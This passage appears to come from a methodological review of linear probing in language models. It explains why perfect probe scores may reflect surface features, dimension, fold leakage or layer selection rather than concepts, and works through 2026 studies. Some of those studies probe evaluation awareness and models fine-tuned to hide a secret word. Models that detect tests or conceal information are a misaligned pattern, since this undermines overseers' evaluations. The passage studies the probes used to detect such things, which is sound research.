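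Bayes' rule turns this into a calculation. Let E be the hypothesis that the network has a representation specific to the concept, and start with a probability of 0.5 for E. After a perfect score, the probability of E is

P(E | perfect) = P(perfect | E) × 0.5 / [P(perfect | E) × 0.5 + P(perfect | not E) × 0.5]

The figures in this table are invented for illustration. In the first row, the texts in the two categories differ in so many ways that a probe would almost certainly separate them even if the model did not represent the concept. In the second row, the researcher has matched the texts so closely that a probe would rarely separate them without such a representation.

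| Texts | P(perfect \| E) | P(perfect \| not E) | Probability of E after a perfect score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.51 |
| Matched | 0.99 | 0.05 | 0.95 |

The network, the probe and the score are the same in both rows. With distinct texts, the perfect score is only 1.04 times as likely if E is true as if it is false, so it should barely change anyone's mind about E. With matched texts, it is 19.8 times as likely.

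The starting probability also affects the result, but it doesn't change this contrast. A starting probability of 0.2 rises to 0.21 with distinct texts and to 0.83 with matched ones, while 0.8 rises to 0.81 and 0.99 respectively.

With distinct texts, an imperfect score would be more informative than a perfect one. An imperfect score has a probability of 0.01 if E is true and 0.05 if E is false, so it would lower the probability of E from 0.5 to 0.17. But by these figures, only 3% of experiments on distinct texts would produce an imperfect score.

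Researchers who reconstruct images from brain activity have used the same reasoning. *Phantom Evidence* (2026) deals with cases where a generative model produces a convincing image that depends little on the brain data. One of its examples tests whether a reconstruction can pick out the right image from 100 candidates. A genuine reconstruction succeeds about 90% of the time, while a spurious one succeeds about 1% of the time if the candidates are hard enough to tell apart, so a success is about 90 times as likely if the reconstruction is genuine.

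*Spurious reconstruction from brain activity* (Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues, 2024) explains how a result can become weaker evidence as methods improve. When realistic images were hard to generate, a realistic reconstruction was a reasonable sign that the method had captured what the person saw. Image generators now produce realistic pictures from almost any input, so realism no longer supports that conclusion. Perfect probe scores may similarly have become weaker evidence of concept encoding if modern networks make most differences between texts easy to extract.

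### Why many perfect pairs add little

Fifteen perfect pairs look like much stronger evidence than one. If the fifteen results were independent, the ratio of 1.04 would apply fifteen times, raising the probability of E from 0.5 to 0.65 even with distinct texts. The 45 pairs from ten categories, if likewise independent, would raise it to 0.86.

But the results are not independent, because they all come from the same dataset. If a researcher collected the examples of each emotion from a different source, every pair differs in source, and that one difference explains all fifteen scores. Once the first few pairs separate perfectly, the rest almost certainly will too, whether or not the network encodes the emotions. In the extreme case where all the pairs succeed or fail together, the probability of E stays at 0.51 however many pairs there are.

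Three binary surface features can be enough to perfectly separate every pair among eight emotions. Suppose that texts about these emotions are either short or long, in the first or third person, and in the past or present tense. These features have eight combinations, and each emotion happens to have its own. Angry texts might be short, first-person and present-tense, and sad texts long, first-person and past-tense.

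Any two of the eight emotions now differ in at least one feature. Of the 28 pairs, 12 differ in one feature, 12 in two and 4 in all three. If the activations encode these features linearly but nothing about emotion, probes still separate all 28 pairs perfectly. With ten binary features, each of 1,024 categories would have its own combination, and probes would perfectly separate more than half a million pairs.

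One-versus-rest probes don't expose the problem here. A probe for anger can add one point for each feature that matches the angry combination. Angry texts then score 3 and all others score at most 2, so the AUROC is 1.0. The same scoring works for the other seven emotions.

One-versus-rest probes do help when the categories differ along a single line, for example because their texts are short, medium and long. As the first section explained, all three pairs separate perfectly, but the middle category scores 0.5 against the other two. With six categories spaced along a line, all fifteen pairs separate perfectly, but the one-versus-rest scores are 1.0 for the two end categories, 0.8 for their neighbours and 0.6 for the two in the middle. Perfect pairwise scores with poor one-versus-rest scores therefore suggest that the categories share one or a few dimensions.

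### Separable groupings without a meaning

Activations usually have thousands of dimensions, which creates a different problem. Suppose the texts for six emotions form six compact clusters whose means are affinely independent. Three points are affinely independent if they do not lie on one line, four if they do not lie in one plane, and so on. Six affinely independent points require only five dimensions, so in a space of thousands, six cluster means would fail this condition only if they were arranged in an unusual way.

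Now divide the six emotions into two groups in any way at all. Give each emotion in one group the target +1 and each emotion in the other the target −1. A probe that hits the targets exactly must satisfy

w·μᵢ + b = tᵢ for i = 1, …, 6

where μᵢ is the mean activation for emotion i and tᵢ is its target. This is a system of six equations with thousands of unknowns, and affine independence guarantees that it has a solution for every choice of targets. If every activation lies within a distance r of its cluster's mean, no text's score can differ from its target by more than ‖w‖r. The two groups therefore separate perfectly whenever ‖w‖r is less than 1, which is what "compact" has to mean here.

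Six emotions can be divided into two groups in 31 ways: 6 set one emotion against five, 15 set two against four, and 10 set three against three. This counts each division once, regardless of which group is called positive.

If the emotions are anger, fear, sadness, joy, pride and relief, one of these groupings separates negative emotions from positive ones. Another separates anger, pride and relief from fear, sadness and joy, which corresponds to no obvious concept. If the clusters are compact enough, probes would score perfectly on both groupings. A researcher who tested only the first could easily report that the model has a "direction for negative emotion". The model may well have one, but the perfect score is not evidence for it, because a probe would have scored just as well on the second grouping.

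Fewer groupings are linearly separable in three dimensions. The eight emotions in the previous constructed example have 127 two-way groupings, and a linear probe with access only to length, person and tense can separate 51 of them perfectly. It can't, for example, separate texts with an odd number of the features "long", "third-person" and "past-tense" from texts with an even number. All 127 groupings are separable if the emotions instead form eight compact clusters whose means are affinely independent, which requires seven dimensions.

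### Arbitrary groupings as a control

Meaningless groupings can therefore serve as a control. A researcher who claims that a model represents negative emotion could run the test as follows:

1. List all groupings of the same sizes as the one of interest. For three emotions against three, there are ten.
2. Train a probe for each of the ten, at the same layer and with the same penalty and folds.
3. Compare the score for negative against positive emotions with the other nine.

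If all ten scores are near 1.0, the result shows only that the six categories form distinct clusters. If the grouping by negative emotion scores clearly higher than the others, this is evidence that the negative emotions have something in common.

The group sizes have to match because they affect the score even when no grouping is special. Suppose that the six cluster means are all the same distance apart and that the texts scatter equally in every direction. If two single emotions lie d' standard deviations apart, groups of m and n emotions have a separation of

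d' × √((1/m + 1/n) / 2)

The separation is 77% of d' for one emotion against five, and 58% of d' for three against three. The formula from the first section converts these separations into AUROCs.

| Separation of two emotions | AUROC, one against one | AUROC, one against five | AUROC, three against three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.921 | 0.863 | 0.793 |
| 3 | 0.983 | 0.950 | 0.890 |
| 4 | 0.998 | 0.986 | 0.949 |
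| 5 | 0.9998 | 0.997 | 0.979 |
| 6 | 0.99999 | 0.9995 | 0.993 |

At a separation of 3, a probe for anger against the other five emotions would score 0.950, and an arbitrary three-against-three probe would score 0.890. Anger would look special even though the six emotions are arranged symmetrically. The table also shows that the control stops working at a separation of 6 or more, because even arbitrary groupings score close to the ceiling and a meaningful one can score only slightly higher.

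Six categories are also too few for a convincing significance test. If nothing distinguishes the ten ways to split them three against three, the grouping of interest ranks first with probability 1/10. Eight categories can be split four against four in 35 ways, which lowers the probability to 1/35. Some of the other groupings may also be meaningful, for instance if they separate intense emotions from mild ones. A grouping can also rank first because of a surface feature, such as the negative texts all being longer, so the control cannot replace matched texts.

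Other random controls are easier to pass. If a researcher assigns labels at random to individual texts, as in some control tasks, the labels no longer follow the clusters, and a probe should fail on held-out texts. Arbitrary groupings keep the clusters intact, so they measure how well a probe can do just because the clusters are distinct.

Comparing a probe with random directions is an even weaker control, because a random direction in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically captures only 1/64 of the distance between two clusters. Even if the clusters lie eight standard deviations apart, the expected AUROC is only about 0.54. A probe that separated two sets of texts by length alone would therefore pass. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) uses this control in studying whether activations distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones. Random directions had an AUROC near 0.5 at every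 layer in all six of its models, and the paper concludes that the separation is specific to its probe direction. In one of the six models, the probe's scores also reversed on a new benchmark, with an AUROC of about 0.3 when the researchers averaged activations over tokens. The activations still separated the prompts, but which group scored higher depended on the benchmark.

### Combinations of unrelated features

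The argument about groupings assumes an idealised geometry, but a linear probe can also predict a meaningless label in a real large language model. The label is the XOR ("exclusive or") of two features, which is true when exactly one of them is true. As with the cities and countries in the previous section, no weighted sum of the two features ranks XOR cases better than chance. A probe using only these two features can reach 75% accuracy by predicting "yes" whenever at least one is true, but its AUROC is still 0.5.

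One test used Marks and Tegmark's statements about the locations of cities, together with their negations, with "Alice:" in front of half of them and "Bob:" in front of the rest. The XOR of "begins with Alice" and "contains the word not" is a label with no natural meaning and no apparent use. Yet linear probes on layer 14 of LLaMA-2-13B predicted it with perfect or near-perfect accuracy on held-out statements. Removing the average difference between negated and affirmative statements made a linear probe for "not" fail, but linear probes could still predict the XOR.

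This complicates the first step in the case for encoding, which holds that if a linear probe succeeds where a weighted sum of words would fail, the network must have combined the words. The network did combine them for the Alice label. After its weights are randomly shuffled, probes can still detect "Alice" and "not", but the XOR probe does no better than the 75% baseline, so the combination depends on what the network learned in training. However, the network had no evident reason to represent this particular combination. A successful probe can therefore show that a network has done some computation without showing that it computed a concept.

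Probes may be able to use complicated combinations of words as well as simple ones. If a small model makes "contains *great*, or contains *positive*, but not both" available to a linear probe, the probe may correctly classify film reviews as rightly or wrongly labelled without using a representation of truth.

It is unclear why a model would make such combinations decodable. It may compute each feature slightly differently when the other is present, and in a high-dimensional space a probe can pick up even a slight difference if it is systematic. The early layers may also compute many combinations because it is not yet determined which ones later layers will use. A model could have a direct use for combinations involving "not", since negation changes the meaning of the text around it. But the same effect appears when one feature is whether a text ends in "true" or "false" and the other is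 whether it ends in "banana" or "shed", and a use for that combination is much harder to imagine.

It is also unclear how general the effect is. In a preliminary test on a different model, with product reviews instead of city statements, probes for the name and for the review's sentiment each exceeded 90% accuracy, but the XOR probe reached at most 75%, no better than the baseline.

If all such combinations were as prominent as the features themselves, linear probes would generalise much worse than they do. In statements that all begin with "Alice", a statement's truth and the XOR of truth with "Alice" are opposites, so a probe could learn either one. If it learned the XOR, it would give the wrong answer for every "Bob" statement. But a truth probe trained on the "Alice" statements works well on the "Bob" statements, although truth probes transfer less well from affirmative to negated statements.

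This is probably because the activations vary much less along the XOR direction. When directions are ranked by how much the activations vary along them, "not" appears on the first and "Alice" on the third, but their XOR becomes visible only from about the sixth onward. An accuracy or AUROC near 1.0 does not reflect this difference, because both depend only on whether the classes overlap. Reporting the share of variation along a probe's direction would help distinguish a prominent feature from an incidental one.

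### A precedent in brain decoding

A version of this problem with pairwise scores has already come up in brain decoding research. In a pairwise identification test, a decoder uses a person's brain activity to predict the features of the image they saw. The decoder succeeds if its prediction is closer to the features of that image than to those of another image, so chance is 50%.

Shirakawa and colleagues calculated how well a decoder would do if it could recover only the category of an image, such as "animal" or "building". Suppose there are k equally large categories. The other image comes from the same category with probability 1/k, and the decoder then has to guess. Otherwise it succeeds with probability q. Its expected accuracy is

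(1/k) × 0.5 + (1 − 1/k) × q

If the decoder always detects a difference in category, q is 1 and the accuracy is 1 − 1/(2k), which is 75% for two categories, 90% for five and 95% for ten. A method can thus score 95% without recovering anything that distinguishes one animal from another.

*Seeing Without Seeing* (Zhang, Liang and Zhou, 2026) adds a correction for small test sets. An image cannot be its own competitor, so with n images, the probability that the competitor comes from the same category is (n/k − 1)/(n − 1), which is less than 1/k. The correction raises the expected accuracy from 83.3% to 85.3% for 18 images in three categories, and from 75% to 77.3% for 12 images in two categories.

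Suppose that a network represents only whether an emotion is positive or negative, and that a researcher uses pairwise probes to test five emotions of each kind. Of the 45 pairs, 25 contain one positive and one negative emotion and have an AUROC of 1.0, while the other 20 have an AUROC of 0.5. The average is 0.78, which could be mistaken for moderate evidence that the network represents ten emotions. Looking at each pair separately would show that the probes only distinguish positive emotions from negative ones.

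A table in which all 45 pairs score 1.0 rules out this explanation. The formula is still relevant because it shows that a decoder's ability to separate categories doesn't indicate what it recovers within them. A probe that perfectly separates texts about grief from texts about rage may not be able to separate mild grief from deep grief, which we might expect it to do if it detected grief itself.

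Shirakawa and colleagues also simulated clustered data and tested a linear decoder on a cluster missing from its training data. With few training clusters, the decoder correctly identified every new example from those clusters and none from the missing one. With enough training clusters, it identified both equally well. The number of clusters it needed grew roughly in proportion to the number of feature dimensions, and adding more examples from the same clusters did not make up for having too few clusters.

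This suggests testing probes on held-out categories as well as held-out texts. A probe for negative emotion could be trained on anger and fear against joy and pride, then tested on sadness and relief. In the symmetrical arrangement behind the table of groupings, such a probe would score 0.5 on the new pair, however well it did on the training categories. For identification tests, Zhang and colleagues recommend drawing the competing images from the same category wherever possible. The equivalent for probes is to compare texts that differ in the concept and in as little else as possible.

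## How dimension, sample size and fold construction affect the score

An AUROC of 1.0 can come partly from how a researcher tests the probe. Activations have thousands of dimensions, while many probe datasets contain only a few hundred texts, so a careless test can produce a perfect score even with meaningless labels.

### Training scores in high dimensions

A straight line can divide three points on a page into any two groups, unless the points all lie on one line. With four points, a line can't make every division. If the points are the corners of a square, no line separates one diagonal pair from the other, which is the XOR pattern from the previous section. There are 16 ways to give each of the four corners one of two labels, and a line can separate the labels in 14 of them.

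Thomas Cover worked out the general count in 1965. It applies to points in general position, which means that no three lie on a line, no four in a plane, and so on up to the dimension of the space. A linear boundary can separate N such points in d dimensions under

2 × [C(N − 1, 0) + C(N − 1, 1) + … + C(N − 1, d)]

different labellings, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. For four points in two dimensions, this gives 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14. If N is at most d + 1, the total is 2^N, which is every possible labelling. If N is 2(d + 1), it is exactly half of them.

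In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a linear boundary can therefore separate up to 4,097 texts under any labelling, and 8,194 texts under half of all labellings. If a researcher labelled 100 texts by tossing a coin, a probe with a weak enough penalty would still score 1.0 on its training texts. Any other labels would give the same training score, so the score carries no information about them. On held-out texts, the same probe would score about 0.5 on average.

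*RAPTOR* (Gao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested how often a linear classifier with very weak penalties could perfectly separate the training examples, using six datasets of human-written text and 28 layers. It found a boundary with no training errors in 152 of the 168 combinations of dataset and layer. The paper calls the test a diagnostic rather than a certificate because the fitting procedure often failed to converge. When that happens, the test can miss a boundary that exists but can't report one that doesn't, so 152 is probably an undercount.

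These results say little about how well a probe will do on new texts, as four of the six datasets show:

| Dataset | Layers separable on training data | Held-out accuracy at the best layer, across six models |
|---|---|---|
| Cities (true and false locations) | 26 of 28 | 98.8% to 99.9% |
| Sarcasm (headlines) | 28 of 28 | 89.6% to 96.5% |
| CounterFact (true and false facts) | 22 of 28 | 80.0% to 90.9% |
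| HateXplain (hate speech) | 26 of 28 | 74.1% to 79.0% |

Cities and HateXplain have the same count on training data, but their held-out accuracies differ by more than 19 points. The 152 combinations support a claim about dimension and sample size, but are not evidence that a network encodes sarcasm or hate speech.

### Adding up weak differences

The previous section showed that sixteen moderate surface features can together separate two categories almost perfectly. Much weaker features can do the same if there are enough of them. A feature that separates two categories by half a standard deviation has an AUROC of only 0.64 and would not look important to a person reading the texts. If 100 such features are independent, their combined separation is 0.5 × √100 = 5 standard deviations, and the AUROC is 0.9998.

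This calculation assumes that the probe already has the best weights. A real probe has to estimate them from its training texts, and here high dimension is a handicap. Suppose that the two category means lie D standard deviations apart, and that activations vary equally in all p dimensions. A very simple linear probe uses the difference between the two average training activations as its weights. With m training texts per category, each of the p weights has a sampling error with variance 2/m. The separation on held-out texts is then roughly

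D² / √(D² + 2p/m)

For D = 5 and p = 4,096:

| Training texts per category | Held-out separation | Held-out AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.86 | 0.729 |
| 40 | 1.65 | 0.878 |
| 400 | 3.71 | 0.996 |
| 4,000 | 4.81 | 0.9997 |

High dimension therefore guarantees a perfect training score but, under these assumptions, lowers the held-out score, because more weights have to be estimated from the same texts. The objection that anything is separable in 4,096 dimensions applies to the training score and can't account for a perfect held-out score. To reach a held-out score of 0.998 with 40 training texts per category, the true separation would have to be about 8 standard deviations.

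Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so probes usually need fewer texts than the table implies. Gao and colleagues tested a related theory, in which accuracy depends on the ratio of texts to dimensions. They trained probes on subsets of different sizes in 12 combinations of model, dataset and layer. The theory's predictions had a median correlation of 0.90 with the measured accuracy. However, the dimension stayed fixed within each combination, so the experiment shows that accuracy depends on the number of texts but cannot show that it depends on the ratio. Gao and colleagues also report the correlation for whichever penalty made it highest.

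### Related texts in different folds

Held-out texts are a fair test only if the probe has not trained on close variants of them. Suppose a researcher writes ten templates for angry texts and ten for sad ones, then fills in each template five times with different names and places, making 50 texts per category. Under random stratified folds, a held-out text shares its template with at least one training text about 1,699 times in 1,700. A probe that recognises templates can infer the label from them, and it will score close to 1.0 even if the activations represent nothing common to the angry templates.

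Grouped folds put all five siblings in the same fold, so a probe is never tested on a template it was trained on. If it has only learned to recognise individual templates, its AUROC falls to about 0.5. The right group depends on what the texts share. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) has eight types of scenario and holds out one whole type at a time. It also runs its Chinese and English versions separately, so that no probe trains on a translation of a test scenario. *LLMs Encode Relevance as a Layer-Wise Cross-Lingual Signal* (2026) tests whether activations show that a document is relevant to a search query, and it keeps all documents for a query in the same fold. One of its datasets has 54 queries, so each test fold contains only 10 or 11, and the number of queries is a better guide to the sample size than the number of documents.

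Leakage of this kind was small in several studies that measured it. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) looks for signs of false answers in a model's activations, using 1,138 questions about 278 financial documents. Splitting questions about the same document across folds raised the AUROC by up to 0.03. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, keeping all variants of a problem in the same fold changed the AUROC by at most 0.003 in each of five models.

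Grouping statements by subject can even raise the score. Gao and colleagues repeated their CounterFact test with all statements about each subject on the same side of the split. Their probe's average accuracy over six models was 85.8%, compared with 84.3% for random splits. On Cities, grouping made almost no difference.

One possible explanation is that related texts help a probe only if they have the same label. If a dataset contains a true and a false statement about each subject, a random split will often put one in the training data and the other in the test data. A probe that links the subject to the label it saw in training will get the test statement wrong. The same problem affects the matched texts that critics ask for, such as Keeman's pairs of emotional and neutral vignettes. Both members of a pair should go in the same fold, or the score may be too low.

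### Differences that no split can reveal

Grouped folds remove a shortcut when some test texts lack the related training text it depends on. They don't remove a difference that runs through a whole category, such as the exclamation marks in the previous section, because it is present in every split. If one language model wrote every angry text and another wrote every sad text, only texts from another source could show that the probe had learned writing style.

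*When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (Bersia and Gaintseva, 2026) shows how easily a label can coincide with something else. The researchers fine-tuned copies of the model Qwen3-8B to play a guessing game. Each copy had one of five secret words, such as "leaf" or "moon", and learned not to say it. The four copies for each word differed in how strictly they refused to reveal it and in how much ordinary conversation their training data contained. The researchers then trained logistic regression probes to predict the word from the activations, with a sixth label for the original model.

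Stratified five-fold cross-validation gave AUROCs between 0.9997 and 1.0000 in all fifteen combinations of prompt type and layer, including those whose prompts had nothing to do with the game. But each copy, or checkpoint, contributed about 100 responses to each test, and random folds put about 80 of them in the training data. Fine-tuning changes a network's weights, so each checkpoint may leave a distinctive pattern in every activation it produces. A probe could learn the patterns of the four "leaf" checkpoints and score 1.0 without detecting anything about leaves.

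Bersia and Gaintseva acknowledge that their folds were not grouped by checkpoint, and that the result may reflect stable checkpoint signatures as well as the concept. They also trained probes under one combination of prompt type and fine-tuning recipe, tested them under others, and report that the probes transferred across many of them. Where the recipe changed, the test responses came from a different checkpoint, so a signature unique to one checkpoint cannot explain the transfer. This is better evidence for a trace of the word than the near-perfect AUROC is. They could also have grouped the folds by holding out one of the four checkpoints for each word.

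In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, Zolfaghari (2026) fine-tuned one copy of a model on correct answers and another on plausible but false ones, then trained probes to tell the two copies' activations apart. In four of five architectures, the AUROC exceeded 0.9997 within the first few layers. Grouping the folds by question lowered the AUROC by less than 0.007 in most models and by 0.019 at most.

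That check rules out memorised questions but not a checkpoint signature, because every "honest" activation in a comparison comes from one copy and every "dishonest" activation from the other. Zolfaghari tested for a signature separately and found that fine-tuning alone gave an AUROC of about 0.99 to 1.00 from the first layer onward, whatever the training data contained. Zolfaghari argues from the directions involved that this signature is largely distinct from the honesty signal, but the signature alone is still enough to produce a score near 1.0. The AUROC for honesty also fell almost to chance on paraphrased questions.

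### Choosing the best layer

Researchers usually probe many layers and often report the best score. Even with random labels, the best of many scores is above 0.5. With 100 texts per category, the five-fold mean of an uninformative probe varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.04. The highest of 32 independent scores would be about 0.59 on average, and with 20 texts per category it would be about 0.70. Neighbouring layers have similar activations, so their scores are not independent and the real inflation is smaller.

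Selecting the best layer also matters when the true AUROC is close to 1. Suppose the true separation is four standard deviations, or an AUROC of 0.998. A test fold with 20 texts from each category will then have a perfect ranking about two times in three, and all five folds will be perfect about one time in eight. A researcher who tries dozens of layers has a good chance of finding one that scores exactly 1.000, even though the categories overlap at every layer.

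Nested cross-validation prevents this by keeping the test texts out of every choice. For each of the five outer folds, the researcher:

1. sets the outer fold aside;
2. runs a second cross-validation on the remaining texts, for every layer and penalty under consideration;
3. picks the combination with the best average score;
4. retrains the probe on all the remaining texts with that combination;
5. scores the outer fold once.

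*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* chooses the penalty by nested cross-validation. For each of the five outer folds, it tries eight values on the remaining four folds, training on three and scoring the fourth in turn. Each layer therefore requires 160 inner probes and five final ones. If the texts form groups, the inner folds must also keep each group together.

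Researchers can also avoid choosing a single layer. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) trains a probe on every layer except the earliest and feeds all their scores into a second classifier. It trains this classifier on scores from an inner cross-validation, because a probe's scores on its own training texts would look far too reliable. Researchers can instead choose a probe on one dataset and report results on others. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) trained 480 probes, one for each of 80 layers and six training sets, and kept the probe from each training set with the highest AUROC on a single dataset. This design is sound for the later tests, but the six winning scores on the selection dataset are too high.

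### Permutation tests and what they rule out

A permutation test measures how well a procedure scores when the labels are unrelated to the data. The researcher repeatedly shuffles the labels and reruns the whole procedure. The p-value is one plus the number of shuffled runs that match or beat the real score, divided by one plus the number of shuffles. With 200 shuffles, the p-value can't go below 1/201, or about 0.005.

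*From Behavior to Mechanism* (Jalal-Kamali, 2026) combines this test with most of the precautions described so far. Jalal-Kamali gave 100 requests to Llama-3.3-70B, each in mild conflict with the values language models are usually trained on. The model answered 58 and asked for clarification on the other 42. Jalal-Kamali then trained a probe to predict which it would do from the activation at the last token of the prompt. The paper notes that a probe with 8,192 inputs and 100 examples will fit its training data perfectly whether or not there is a signal. The study therefore used stratified five-fold cross-validation, chose the penalty in nested folds, and ran 200 shuffles at each of the 20 layers tested.

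Balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on the two classes, rose from 0.63 at layer 0 to a plateau between 0.83 and 0.87 from layer 36 onward. At every tested layer from 16 onward, it was higher than in all 200 shuffled runs.

The design has two small gaps. The nested folds chose the penalty but not the layer, so the peak of 0.866 is biased upward, but only slightly, because scores plateau across eleven tested layers. Each layer also had its own permutation test, and a strict correction for 20 tests requires a p-value below 0.0025, which 200 shuffles can't provide. Comparing the best layer's real score with the best layer's score in each shuffled run would have solved both problems.

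A permutation test rules out only chance. A probe that separates angry texts from sad ones by length passes easily, because shuffling the labels also breaks the link between length and label. Shuffling can also miss leakage. In the example with twenty templates, shuffling the labels of individual texts gives texts from the same template different labels, so the shuffled runs score about 0.5 while the real run still benefits from the shared templates. To test for this leakage, the researcher has to shuffle labels by whole template.

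Jalal-Kamali therefore added a second comparison, with a probe on a much smaller model that had not produced the responses. That probe reached 0.72, presumably because some requests are visibly more ambiguous than others. The relevant margin is about 14 points over the small model, rather than 37 over chance. Jalal-Kamali accepts that part of this smaller margin may also come from the larger model processing the same prompt in more detail.

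*Confidently Wrong* makes a similar comparison using a copy of Qwen3-8B with random weights. Shuffled labels gave an AUROC of about 0.5, the chance level, but a probe on the untrained network reached 0.625. An untrained network has learned nothing about finance or truth, so this probe must have relied on surface features of the text. The paper therefore compares its results with a baseline of 0.63.

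### The ceiling in trained networks

The clearest evidence on the ceiling comes from *Calibrated concept profiles* (Wilam, 2026), which followed OpenCoder-1.5B, a language model for code, through its training. The study tested the model on elements of Python such as the "for" loop. One set of prompts used the element in its normal role, and the other contained the same word elsewhere, mostly in a comment, a string or a name. The probes' task was to tell the two sets apart using the model's activation at that word.

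Wilam built the prompts for each element from eight structurally different cores and grouped the folds so that each held out whole cores. Probes with shuffled labels had an accuracy of 0.50. The first two columns of results below are medians over 164 elements. The last column shows the median rise in the model's prediction loss, over 16 elements, when Wilam switched off the neurons most responsive to an element, compared with switching off random neurons.

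| Training tokens so far | Probe accuracy | Probe margin | Extra loss without the element's neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.653 | 3.2 | – |
| 4.2 billion | 0.998 | 13.8 | 0.06 |
| 84 billion | 0.999 | 16.5 | 0.25 |
| 2 trillion | 0.999 | 14.8 | 0.40 |

The untrained network had the same number of dimensions, the same prompts and the same folds, yet no element reached an accuracy of 0.99. Dimension and fold construction therefore can't account for the near-perfect scores. Training must have made the difference easier to extract, which partly supports the encoding view.

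After the first checkpoint, though, accuracy and AUROC stopped reflecting changes in the network. The median AUROC was 1.000 at every trained checkpoint, and 145 to 148 of the 164 elements had an accuracy of at least 0.99. Meanwhile, the effect on the loss of switching off the neurons grew more than sixfold, so the network was evidently still changing in ways that mattered to its predictions. The probe's margin, which is the distance of held-out prompts from the boundary, did keep changing, but it rose and then fell, while the effect on the loss rose throughout.

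It is less clear what the probes detected. OpenCoder processes code from left to right, so the activation at "for" can reflect only that word and what precedes it. In a real loop, "for" starts a line. In most of the comparison prompts, it follows something like a quotation mark or a comment sign. Probes for many of the 164 elements could therefore do well by making the same distinction, whether the word is active code. Grouping by core doesn't prevent this, because the difference is present in every core.

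Wilam also ran a harder comparison, between "for" in a loop and "for" in a comprehension, which is an expression that builds a list. Both are active code, and the median accuracy was again 0.999 in the trained network, against 0.68 to 0.75 in the untrained one. But the probe could still be using position in the line, since only the loop starts a line.

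## Experiments in which probes read format, source or wording

Researchers often take each category's examples from a different existing dataset, so the categories also differ in layout, subject and style. Several 2026 studies tested how far these differences explain high probe scores.

### Three benchmarks for three kinds of reasoning

*Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) examines the claim that language models represent different kinds of reasoning separately. Deduction draws a conclusion that must follow from the premises, induction generalises from examples, and abduction looks for the best explanation of observations. The researchers gave Qwen3-14B 250 tasks of each kind, 750 in total, and took each kind from a different benchmark.

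| Benchmark | Label | Task | Answer options | Model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LogiQA 2.0 | Deductive | Logic problems about a passage | 4 | 73.2% |
| ARC-Challenge | Inductive | Science questions | 4 | 93.6% |
| αNLI | Abductive | Choosing the hypothesis that best explains two observations | 2 | 91.2% |

They trained a logistic regression probe at each layer on the activation at the last token of the prompt, using stratified five-fold cross-validation. At layer 32 of 40, the probe predicted the kind of reasoning with 100% accuracy. A permutation test with 5,000 shuffles gave p < 0.0002.

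Perfect three-way accuracy implies perfect pairwise separation. The probe computes one linear score per category and picks the highest. The deductive score minus the inductive score is also linear, and with perfect accuracy it is positive for every held-out deductive task and negative for every inductive one, so the AUROC for that pair is 1.0 in every fold. The same holds for the other two pairs.

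Accuracy was near chance in the early layers, probably because the prompt template ended every prompt with the same words. The last token therefore enters the network as the same vector in all 750 tasks, and only attention in later layers can add information about the task.

Sahoo and colleagues then looked for a simpler explanation of the perfect score. A probe for the source benchmark necessarily also reached 100%, because the source labels and the reasoning labels divide the tasks identically. When they dropped αNLI and compared only the two benchmarks with four answer options, accuracy stayed near-perfect. The number of options therefore can't be the only difference the probe uses.

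In one of their checks, they report 33.3% accuracy for a classifier given only the number of answer options. It should have reached 66.7%. Only the abductive tasks have two options, so the classifier can label all 250 of them correctly, and guessing between the other two labels gets half of the remaining 500 right. A classifier that gives every task the same label scores 33.3%, so something in this check probably went wrong.

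### Regressing out the source

Sahoo and colleagues' main result comes from regressing out three nuisance features: the source benchmark, the number of options and the length of the model's response. They fitted a regression that predicts each entry of the activation from these features, then subtracted the prediction, leaving a residual with no linear relationship to them. Probe accuracy fell from 100% to about 33.5%, close to the 33.3% expected by chance, and they conclude that format differences account for the entire separation.

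That conclusion doesn't follow, because source and label are identical in this dataset. If a regression knows only which benchmark a task came from, its best prediction is the mean activation for that benchmark. Every deductive task comes from LogiQA and every LogiQA task is deductive, so the residual is

r = h − μ(source) = h − μ(label)

where h is the activation and μ is a mean over tasks. All three categories now have a mean of zero. (The researchers used ridge regression, which shrinks the predictions a little, so a trace of the original differences may remain.)

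With equal means, logistic regression has nothing to learn. Start with all weights at zero, so that the probe gives each category a probability of 1/3. The gradient of the loss for category k is then

(1/3) × (sum of all residuals) − (sum of the residuals in category k)

and both sums are zero. The loss is convex, so a point with zero gradient is its minimum, and training leaves the weights at zero. The probe performs at chance, whatever network the activations came from. Small differences between the category means reappear when the probe trains on only four of the five folds, but they don't help it on the held-out texts.

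Suppose one entry of the activation were 1 for every deductive task, 2 for every inductive task and 3 for every abductive task. This entry would be an ideal representation of the kind of reasoning, but subtracting the benchmark means would reduce it to 0 for all 750 tasks. The same would happen to an entry that recorded only the benchmark.

The fall to chance was therefore certain in advance, whether or not Qwen3-14B represents kinds of reasoning. The experiment shows that this dataset can't be used to distinguish a representation of reasoning from a representation of source, so the model may still represent reasoning. Sahoo and colleagues partly acknowledge this in their limitations, writing that including the source may remove genuine signal. They leave a regression on only option count and response length to future work.

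That regression would be more informative, but removing the effect of response length could also remove some of the signal the probe is meant to detect. The model writes its response after the point where the researchers recorded the activation, and if deductive problems take more steps to solve, the kind of reasoning partly determines the length.

### When regressing out a feature works

Regressing out a nuisance feature can work when the feature varies within each category. Suppose two equally common categories are coded y = +1 and y = −1, and a nuisance feature z has correlation ρ with y. If an entry of the activation encodes only y, regressing out z reduces the gap between the two category means to 1 − ρ² of its original size. If the entry is a linear function of z alone, the gap disappears.

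| Correlation between feature and label | Share of a genuine gap that survives |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 75% |
| 0.9 | 19% |
| 0.99 | 2% |
| 1 | 0% |

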